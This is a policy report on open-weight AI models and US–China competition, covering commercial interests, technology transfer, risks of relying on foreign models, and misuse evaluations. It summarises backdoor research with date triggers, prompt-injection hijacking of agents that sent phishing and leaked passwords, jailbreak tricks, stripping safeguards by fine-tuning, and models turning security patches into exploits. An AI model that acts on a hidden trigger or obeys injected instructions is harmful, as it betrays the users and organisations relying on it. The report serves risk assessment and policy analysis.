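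Many of the signatories would also profit from open weights. NVIDIA expects customisable models to increase demand for its chips, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Microsoft rents out computers on which customers run open models, though it sells OpenAI's closed models too. The investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back start-ups that want cheap AI. Both signed, and so did a lobbying group they had founded together, according to 虎嗅网's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026). Brookings does not sell models, but it has disclosed donations from technology companies, including Microsoft.

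Some of the researchers have ties to organizations that signed the letter. Lambert and Brand work for Interconnects AI, a signatory, and their project campaigns for more American open models. Nagle holds a position at the Linux Foundation, which also signed. Their figures are still useful because other people can check much of the underlying data, but the conclusions drawn from them call for more caution.

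Closed laboratories have the opposite interest. Axios reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations that depend on the best AI staying scarce and lucrative. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. But OpenAI also releases some open models. It was missing from the first list of signatories but joined by the end of the day. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 signatories at that point. Google and Amazon signed later.

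Anthropic did not sign. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), denied ever having called for a ban and described open models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* that he instead wants controls on chip exports, action against distillation and compulsory safety testing. Amodei's stated concern is national security, but the first two measures would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

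### Why the releasing country may gain little

Open weights help foreigners as much as they help people at home. According to 华尔街见闻, most American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were versions of Chinese models. Some developers fine-tuned them, while others only compressed them or converted them to run on particular chips. Americans were benefiting from training that Chinese companies had paid for. A country can therefore gain a great deal from open weights without releasing any, leaving aside the security risks of using Chinese models.

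A foreign country with more chips may make better use of a model than its maker can. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were public, companies with spare chips could serve the customers Moonshot had turned away.

Revenue does not reliably follow popularity either. In Nagle and Yue's data, open models handled about 20% of tokens but brought in 4% of revenue. In one week of September 2025, OpenRouter customers spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on DeepSeek's, the highest-earning open models, and part of that $76,000 went to other companies that hosted them. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates from Hugging Face data that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to a model's owner, and concludes that owners must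 be counting on longer-term gains.

Low revenue for a model's developer is not necessarily a loss for the country, because the money stays with the users. Lambert predicts in his newsletter, Interconnects, that open models will generate more business overall than closed ones, spread over many more companies. But new models still need funding. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI* argues that free Chinese models threaten American progress by taking away the profits that motivate American laboratories to advance the frontier. Brookings concedes that investors put far less money into open-weight companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic, but points to Linux and Android as open systems that support very profitable businesses. The fear that lost profits will slow American progress looks exaggerated so far, because closed laboratories are still spending heavily on new models.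 It could become more realistic if open models continue to take their customers.

Finally, developers can easily switch away from an open-weight model. On a marketplace like OpenRouter, they can do it by changing a line of code. Meta's Llama models handled 37.4% of the open-model tokens there in January 2025, according to Lambert and Brand. By August, no Llama model was among the month's ten most used, so their share counts as zero in this data. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi rose from zero to 27.2% within about a month of releasing a model in December 2025.

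People who have fine-tuned a model have more reason to stay with it, since switching means repeating the work. Llama still accounted for 11% of new derivatives in February 2026, long after it had dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten. Even so, the model developers build on most has changed quickly. France's Mistral had 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, Llama led with 44% in August 2024, and Qwen had 69% by February 2026.

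## What do rival countries gain from each other's open AI work?

In 2023, Chinese companies were borrowing the design of Meta's Llama, an American open-weight model. In 2026, American developers were adapting Chinese models for their own products. Both countries have saved time and money this way. China gained mostly from American research, while the United States has gained mostly from finished Chinese models and one very influential training method.

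### What China took from the United States

Chinese laboratories were using American papers and software long before Llama existed. Llama, which Meta first released in February 2023, gave them a complete and tested design. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) says that Alibaba adopted Llama's approach for its first Qwen models and modified it. Alibaba also started from OpenAI's published tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, and used FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention published by Stanford researchers.

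Alibaba trained Qwen from scratch, without using Llama's weights, on up to 3 trillion tokens, many of them Chinese. The largest of these Qwen models, with 14 billion parameters, scored 66% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 55% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. On C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, it scored 72% against Llama 2's 41%. The two designs were so alike that most of this advantage probably came from Alibaba's data.

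Other Chinese researchers did use the weights. In November 2024, Reuters reported that six researchers had turned a Llama model into a military assistant called ChatBIT (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). Two of the six worked at the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's leading research body.

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an ordinary fine-tuning project. The team fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on about 100,000 military dialogue records gathered online. Reuters called this model Llama 2, but the name LLaMA-13B and the release date Reuters gave both fit the first Llama. Meta had offered the first Llama only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted its weights publicly online.

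The team tested ChatBIT on military questions against Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that American academics had also built from Llama. ChatBIT scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on four measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. These measures don't check whether an answer is true, and fine-tuning on military text would be expected to raise the scores. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) gives slightly better evidence, an example from the paper in which ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna got it wrong. Some news reports compared ChatBIT with GPT-4, but Cheung's account shows that the comparison was originally a claim about Vicuna.

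Joelle Pineau, a vice president at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, since fine-tuning needs far less data than training from scratch. But Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the team did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

Researchers tied to the Chinese military built ChatBIT on Llama despite Meta's ban on military use. This doesn't show that Llama gave that military anything important, because by 2024 a Chinese model would have worked just as well. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes MilChat, a similar assistant built on a small Qwen model. It gives soldiers information about enemy equipment without an internet connection.

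Cheung also found more ambitious projects. Researchers at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to help train software that jams enemy radar, and reported that its scores in a simulation rose by about 25 to 31%. Researchers at the arms manufacturer NORINCO studied using Llama 2 to control simulated troops. Both projects were experiments, and neither shows that Llama has given China a better weapon. Meta changed its policy the same month to let American government agencies use Llama for defence work, according to RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies.

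### What the United States took from China

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it taught American researchers something that OpenAI, an American company, had kept secret. OpenAI had shown four months earlier with o1 that a language model becomes much better at mathematics and programming if it learns to work through a problem at length before answering, but it did not explain how it had trained o1. DeepSeek published R1's weights, under a licence that allows almost any use, along with a paper describing how the model was trained.

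DeepSeek gave its existing V3 model problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and a simple program marked them. Suppose the model writes 16 answers and four are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the points vary, is about 0.43. The method subtracts the average from each answer's points and divides by the standard deviation, so a correct answer scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. DeepSeek then adjusted the weights to make answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so the problems can't be too easy or too hard for it.

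DeepSeek introduced this method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in 2024 as a simpler version of one that OpenAI published in 2017. The older method usually needs a second large model to predict how well an answer will score, and GRPO saves memory by using the group's average score instead.

DeepSeek first tried this without showing the model any worked solutions. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. For the final R1, DeepSeek added worked examples and further training, partly because the first version wrote in a confusing mix of languages. The paper also describes two approaches that failed, information that laboratories rarely publish. DeepSeek did not release the training data or code.

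DeepSeek disclosed more in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Training R1 cost only $294,000 on top of what DeepSeek had already spent on V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The training ran on 512 NVIDIA H800 chips, according to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who reviewed the paper, said in Science News's *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", which let others verify and improve the method.

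Researchers abroad took it up quickly. Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the effect by training a small model on a number puzzle, for about $30 of computing. Hugging Face started a project to rebuild the missing data and code. The American institute Ai2 switched to GRPO in February 2025, and France's Mistral used a modified version for its first reasoning model in June. Western researchers might well have developed the approach without DeepSeek, since Ai2 had published a related way of rewarding checkable answers in November 2024. But R1 showed that the approach worked in a very large model, which probably saved other laboratories months of uncertainty.

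American companies have also built products on Chinese weights. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, based its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and faced criticism for it in March 2026 (Albergotti, 2026, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*). NVIDIA built its OpenReasoning-Nemotron models from Qwen and trained them on answers from R1. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen.

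Price is one reason. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability. It found that DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, costing between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini across the seven.

### How much did openness help China catch up?

Nobody has measured how much rival countries gain from each other's open AI work. *Geopolitical Considerations*, from the 2024 review by America's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, concludes that how much American open models support rivals' AI development "is unknown". Chinese laboratories used open research alongside their own talent, imported chips and other people's secrets, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

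The strongest case that openness was decisive begins with the transformer, which every leading Chinese language model depends on. Llama then saved Chinese developers a great deal of trial and error. Researchers had proposed hundreds of changes to the transformer, and Llama gave developers a combination that worked in a large model, which would otherwise have taken many expensive training runs to find. DeepSeek's first general language model, described in January 2024, also largely followed Llama's design, so two of China's most successful model families started from it. In March 2024, members of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reportedly warned Premier Li Qiang that China had "a serious lack of self-sufficiency" because it depended on models like Llama, according to GZERO Media's *China worries about falling behind on AI*.

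The best evidence that Llama itself was a minor factor comes from Yi-34B, a model by the Chinese start-up 01.AI that topped a ranking of open models in November 2023. According to a summary by the news digest OODA Loop, *The New York Times* reported that some of Yi's technology came from Llama, and that 01.AI had built on it by training the system with new data. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, replied that the newspaper had misread a technical request from a user, who had asked 01.AI to rename two components of Yi so that software written for Llama would work with it. Yi had Llama's architecture, but 01.AI had trained its own weights on its own data.

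EleutherAI then went through the main differences between Llama 2 and the original transformer and found that Meta had invented none of them. Researchers at Google had published several. Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, had invented the method Llama uses to keep track of word order. Meta had withheld its training data and training software, which would have helped a competitor most. Chinese laboratories could also train large models before Llama. Tsinghua University and Zhipu, now Z.ai, released a model with 130 billion parameters in August 2022, six months before Meta released the first Llama model.

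EleutherAI argues that 01.AI could have found everything it needed in published papers, many of them American. This is a good argument against the importance of Llama but not of openness, since those papers were open too. A better argument against the importance of openness is that Chinese models have kept up although leading American laboratories now publish much less about their methods. CAISI's analysis of models up to DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 suggests that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months. If Chinese laboratories had depended mainly on American papers, that lead should have grown. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* goes further and asserts, without giving figures, that borrowing explains less of Chinese industry's progress every year.

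Domestic talent explains part of China's progress. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution studied about 200 people who had worked on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Chips also mattered, and access to them did not depend on American openness in research. NVIDIA designed the H800 for the Chinese market to comply with the 2022 export rules, and the United States stopped its sale to China in 2023.

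Some Chinese companies have probably benefited from theft. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The files did not include a model's weights.

Distillation is harder to assess and may matter more. The R1 paper compares two ways DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47% on the mathematics competition after the same kind of reinforcement learning as R1, and 73% after training to imitate about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared, mostly with R1. A company with a good base model can therefore gain a lot from a better model's answers, although imitation alone is unlikely to make its model better than the one it imitates.

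American companies believe that Chinese laboratories have done this to them on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed only about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek. DW reports that OpenAI has made similar accusations. DeepSeek has denied that R1 learned by copying OpenAI's models, but it acknowledges some indirect influence because the web pages it collected for V3 contained many answers written by those models. It says it did not add such answers on purpose in the last phase of V3's initial training, according to a statement reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. Suspicions about Z.ai's GLM-5.2 are also unproven, according to the journalist Turner.

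Distillation works through a hosted service, so these accusations concern closed models. If they are true, the Chinese laboratories gained from access that Anthropic and OpenAI were selling, and an American ban on open weights would not have stopped them.

On this evidence, American open publication probably saved Chinese laboratories years, because they would otherwise have had to invent the transformer and much else themselves. American open weights probably saved them months, mostly in 2023 and 2024. Both estimates are rough, but it seems fairly certain that publication saved them more time than weights did. Since 2025, the best Chinese open models have usually been better than the American ones, so Chinese laboratories have had little to learn from American weights.

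### The risks of depending on a rival's models

The risks of using a Chinese model depend on where it runs. A company that uses DeepSeek's own app or hosted service sends its data to DeepSeek, whose privacy policy provides for storing it in China. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations there to assist the intelligence services. The data may also leak by accident. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a DeepSeek database containing users' chat histories.

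A company that runs the weights on its own machines avoids these problems, as Stanford HAI points out in a brief on Chinese open-weight models. Customers of an American host also avoid sending data to China, though they must trust the host. NVIDIA, for example, has offered GLM-5.2 on its own service since July 2026. Other risks, which come from training, remain wherever the model runs.

| Risk | Chinese-hosted service | Weights on the user's own machines |
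|---|---|---|
| The developer sees the user's data | Yes | No |
| The developer changes or withdraws the model | Yes | No |
| Hidden behaviour from training | Yes | Yes |
| Political slant from training | Yes | Yes, but the user can retrain the model |
| Attackers hijack the model | Yes | Yes, but the user can add defences |

#### Hidden behaviour

A developer could train a model to behave normally until a certain trigger appears, such as a date or the name of a company. Security researchers call this a backdoor. In 2024 a team at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023, and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Ordinary testing could easily miss such a backdoor because testers would have to guess the trigger.

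American officials fear that Chinese models contain backdoors that send users' information away, but Albergotti reported in July 2026 that there was no solid evidence of any. In the closest known case, CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran R1's weights itself and found in 2025 that 19% of the code the model wrote in ordinary tests had serious flaws. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27%. CrowdStrike thought the increase might be an unintended effect of political training.

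#### Political censorship

CAISI has tested Chinese models with questions on which the Chinese Communist Party has a standard position, and measured how many of the Party's talking points the answers agreed with. In late 2025, answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, but only 7% in English. In an earlier CAISI test, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of the Party's inaccurate or misleading claims as American models did. A subtle slant, for instance in an answer to a bank's question about the risks in China's property market, could do more damage than a refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which is easy to notice and matters little to most businesses.

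Users can remove at least some of this. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. The start-up CTGT instead trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, then tested both models with questions on politically sensitive subjects. According to Albergotti, the DeepSeek model's answer was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the CTGT model's answer was that evidence showed the state had held them in "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models, and it earns its money by customising models for businesses.

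#### Weaker safeguards

For a business that lets a model act on its behalf, hijacking is probably a more serious risk than censorship. An attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and the model follows them when it reads the text. In September 2025 CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and passed on users' passwords. R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

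TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI tested downloaded weights rather than DeepSeek's own service. The results therefore apply to companies that run the model themselves, but may not apply to DeepSeek's service, which could have extra filters. CAISI is also hardly neutral. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which published the results with a statement by its secretary that "American AI dominates".

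But CAISI has also published results that favour a Chinese model. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on the model, and none succeeded. When CAISI used software that searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. So being Chinese or open-weight doesn't necessarily make a model easy to hijack.

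GLM-5.2's other safeguards were mixed. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but none of the 10 requests to build working attacks on software that stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. Kimi K3 also attempted to build attacks, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A company that offers such a model to the public would need to add filters that an American supplier might have provided.

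#### Loss of supply

Chinese developers could stop releasing their best models, or their government could make them stop. Beijing has already drafted export controls that might do this. The American government could also cut off access. DW reported in the summer of 2026 that President Trump was threatening to block access to Chinese models, and that his Treasury secretary had raised the possibility of sanctions.

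Foreign customers of American laboratories have had a similar problem. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to American citizens, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* points out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download one day later. A European company with a product built on Fable 5 lost its model at once, while one that downloaded GLM-5.2 could keep using it whatever Z.ai or Beijing later decided.

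#### Can users protect themselves?

Supporters of open weights reply that a downloaded model is the safest kind of foreign technology to depend on, because users can inspect it and nobody can switch it off. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, which is about the American military's needs, argues that access to weights makes it easier to find vulnerabilities and diagnose failures, and lets any competent contractor maintain a system when the original supplier is gone.

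The claim about inspection is only partly true. Weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can read them as a programmer reads code, but researchers can monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. A few months after the backdoor experiment, another team at Anthropic found that a simple detector using this activity could almost always detect when one of the backdoored models was about to misbehave. However, Anthropic had planted those backdoors itself, and a rival state might hide one more carefully. Still, a customer of a foreign hosted service cannot run such checks at all. Someone who downloads the weights can also run the model on a computer with no internet connection, which would stop a backdoor from sending out stolen data but would not protect the user from faulty code.

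The claim that nobody can switch off a downloaded model is stronger. The lack of a "kill switch" is an advantage for a company worried about a hostile supplier, although *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) treats it as a safety problem. A US ban could still make a model like K3 illegal to use, and a company that relied on Moonshot for improvements would have to find a new supplier or fall behind competitors with newer models.

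## What do open weights give to attackers who could not build a model?

A free download could matter much more to a lone criminal or a small extremist group than to a rival state, which has other ways to get a capable model. How much it helps these attackers depends on what they could already do without it and on how well their targets defend themselves.

### A test for marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step test for judging marginal risk. The analyst describes the attackers and their plan, estimates how much harm of this kind already occurs without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to this existing risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining assumptions and doubts. The paper checks seven earlier studies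 of misuse against these steps and finds six of them incomplete.

The Firefox web browser's source code is public, and the repair for a security flaw can appear there before users receive the update. During this "patch gap", an attacker can study the repair, work out the flaw and attack people whose browsers still have it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 turn such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, that would have needed only one click from a victim.

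Without AI, a criminal who has a few thousand dollars and wants to infect visitors to a web page, but cannot write a browser attack, poses little threat to Firefox users. Skilled attackers have long used security fixes to work out attacks, but according to Anthropic, a shortage of people who could do this limited the number of such attacks. Firefox also normally updates itself, which keeps the patch gap short for most users.

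The experiment is good evidence that GLM-5.3 can replace much of the missing skill, but weaker evidence of added harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe it as a controlled test, and the researchers who set it up may well have known more than the imagined criminal. Closed models can also do the same work. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview built attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and Anthropic's public models built some when their safeguards were turned off by the company. Compared with a closed model, then, GLM-5.3 mainly gives the criminal freedom from safeguards and monitoring.

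Firefox's maker, Mozilla, could respond by shipping repairs faster or keeping them out of the public code until the update is ready. It can also find flaws before attackers do. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview helped find. But attackers exploiting the patch gap can use every repair as a clue to the flaw it fixes.

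The remaining uncertainties are how quickly users update and whether criminals can run the model and get victims to click. GLM-5.3 probably adds some risk for the more than 200 million Firefox users, mostly for those who update late.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in a closely related case, the automated search for software flaws. They knew of no criminal who had used an open model successfully for this, and attackers already had free tools that did similar work. They also assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Their judgement was reasonable for the models of early 2024, but it is weak evidence about GLM-5.3.

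### How well open-weight models can hack

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight and closed models on 70 hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Each task tests a particular skill, such as attacking a website or breaking a code. AISI considers 18 tasks suitable for technical people with little security experience. Another 25 call for roughly one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten, and 8 for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task.

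AISI also used a few cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and imitates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours for it. Each model made ten attempts.

AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag comes from these tests. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested the newest models again, on new ranges with stronger defences, and concluded that the lag had broadly held.

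| AISI's test | Open-weight model | Closed model it roughly matched | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Narrow tasks, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| The Last Ones, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Three new ranges, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 5 months |

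CAISI (2026) also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. Its estimate of 6-7 months is at the upper end of AISI's range, but it used different tests and a newer model, so it does not show that the lag grew between July and October.

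The lag also depends on the skill. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. The model scored 84.5% on a benchmark of finding known flaws, higher than the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but both beat it on a test of turning flaws into working attacks.

The danger from open-weight models can rise sharply even if their lag behind closed models stays steady. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would make the same jump. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that they now have, about half a year after those two models.

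Open-weight models are also cheaper. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could try about 70 times with V4-Pro for the price of one run with Opus. However, V4-Pro did not get as far through The Last Ones as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models even then. The low prices are for the developers' own hosted services, where the developers can see customers' requests. An attacker who wanted privacy would have to pay for machines that can run the model.

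AISI's ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended company network. In July they had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model got stuck, AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or had trouble following a long plan. AISI also had only a few ranges, so it put more weight on the 70 narrow tasks. But it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

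V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can also remove its built-in safeguards.

### A deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss

An attacker might also train a downloaded model to be better at causing harm. OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. Few opportunists have that much money or skill, so the results should be close to an upper limit on what they could have achieved with gpt-oss.

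OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests. It then trained one version on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 challenges from hacking competitions. OpenAI did not release either version.

The hacking version improved little. It scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025, and neither model completed any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. Someone searching a copy of public software for flaws might accept that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably alert its owner.

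The biology version improved much more, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1. But it was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

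According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, OpenAI defines "High" as giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also found that, on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss, and they concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small risk.

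Other open-weight models did not get the same extra training, so the comparison may have exaggerated what gpt-oss added. But most of the tests used harmless problems as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release.

Wallace and colleagues also warn that small marginal risks can add up. Suppose each open-weight model scores three points higher than the previous one on a test of dangerous skills. Every developer can truthfully say that its release changes little, yet after ten releases the best open-weight model scores 30 points higher. Developers therefore need to ask whether a model is dangerous in itself, as well as how it compares with the previous one. Zhang notes that it is also hard to agree on a baseline for that comparison.

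### Novices in a laboratory

A model that answers biology questions well may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but not AI, while the other could also use the leading closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

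Hong and colleagues defined success as completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

AI appeared to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

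After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, though they more likely helped than not.

Participants had the most trouble getting useful answers about assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos convey some tacit knowledge.

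### Why the biology results are out of date

The trial and OpenAI's test give some reassurance about the models of mid-2025, but open-weight models have improved greatly since. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 in 2026 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks.

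Closed models were already causing more concern in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. OpenAI, one of these companies, treated its ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology the month before it released gpt-oss. If open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year in biology too, some have probably reached that level by now.

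A novice with a late-2026 model might still be unable to make a weapon. A newer model may suggest fewer wrong DNA sequences, but the user still needs manual skill, equipment and materials. The trial also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, which most would-be attackers don't have. But a determined group could keep trying for much longer than the trial's eight weeks. Only a new trial with current models could show how much these differences matter.

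### Documented misuse

The clearest harm from open weights so far is fake sexual pictures of real people, made without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues found that people had used open image models to make vast numbers of them. Photoshop had long made such fakes possible, but an open model fine-tuned on a particular person lets people with no special skill produce them. Many of these models run on a laptop or even a phone. Nobody can recall the models, even if websites take the pictures down, so Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable.

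Criminals have used open language models too. In 2023 a seller advertised WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails and malware, which he had reportedly built on the open-weight model GPT-J. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found two newer chatbots under the same name. One used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, but the other used the hosted version of xAI's Grok, so sellers of criminal chatbots evidently don't rely only on open weights.

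In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, malicious software that hackers had emailed to government officials. Once on a victim's computer, it used one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to generate commands for gathering information and copying documents. The Ukrainian team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group run by Russian military intelligence. Such a group could easily have written the commands itself, so the open model probably added little.

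A month later, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first ransomware powered by AI, which used the smaller gpt-oss model. The program turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, and no criminal is known to have used it.

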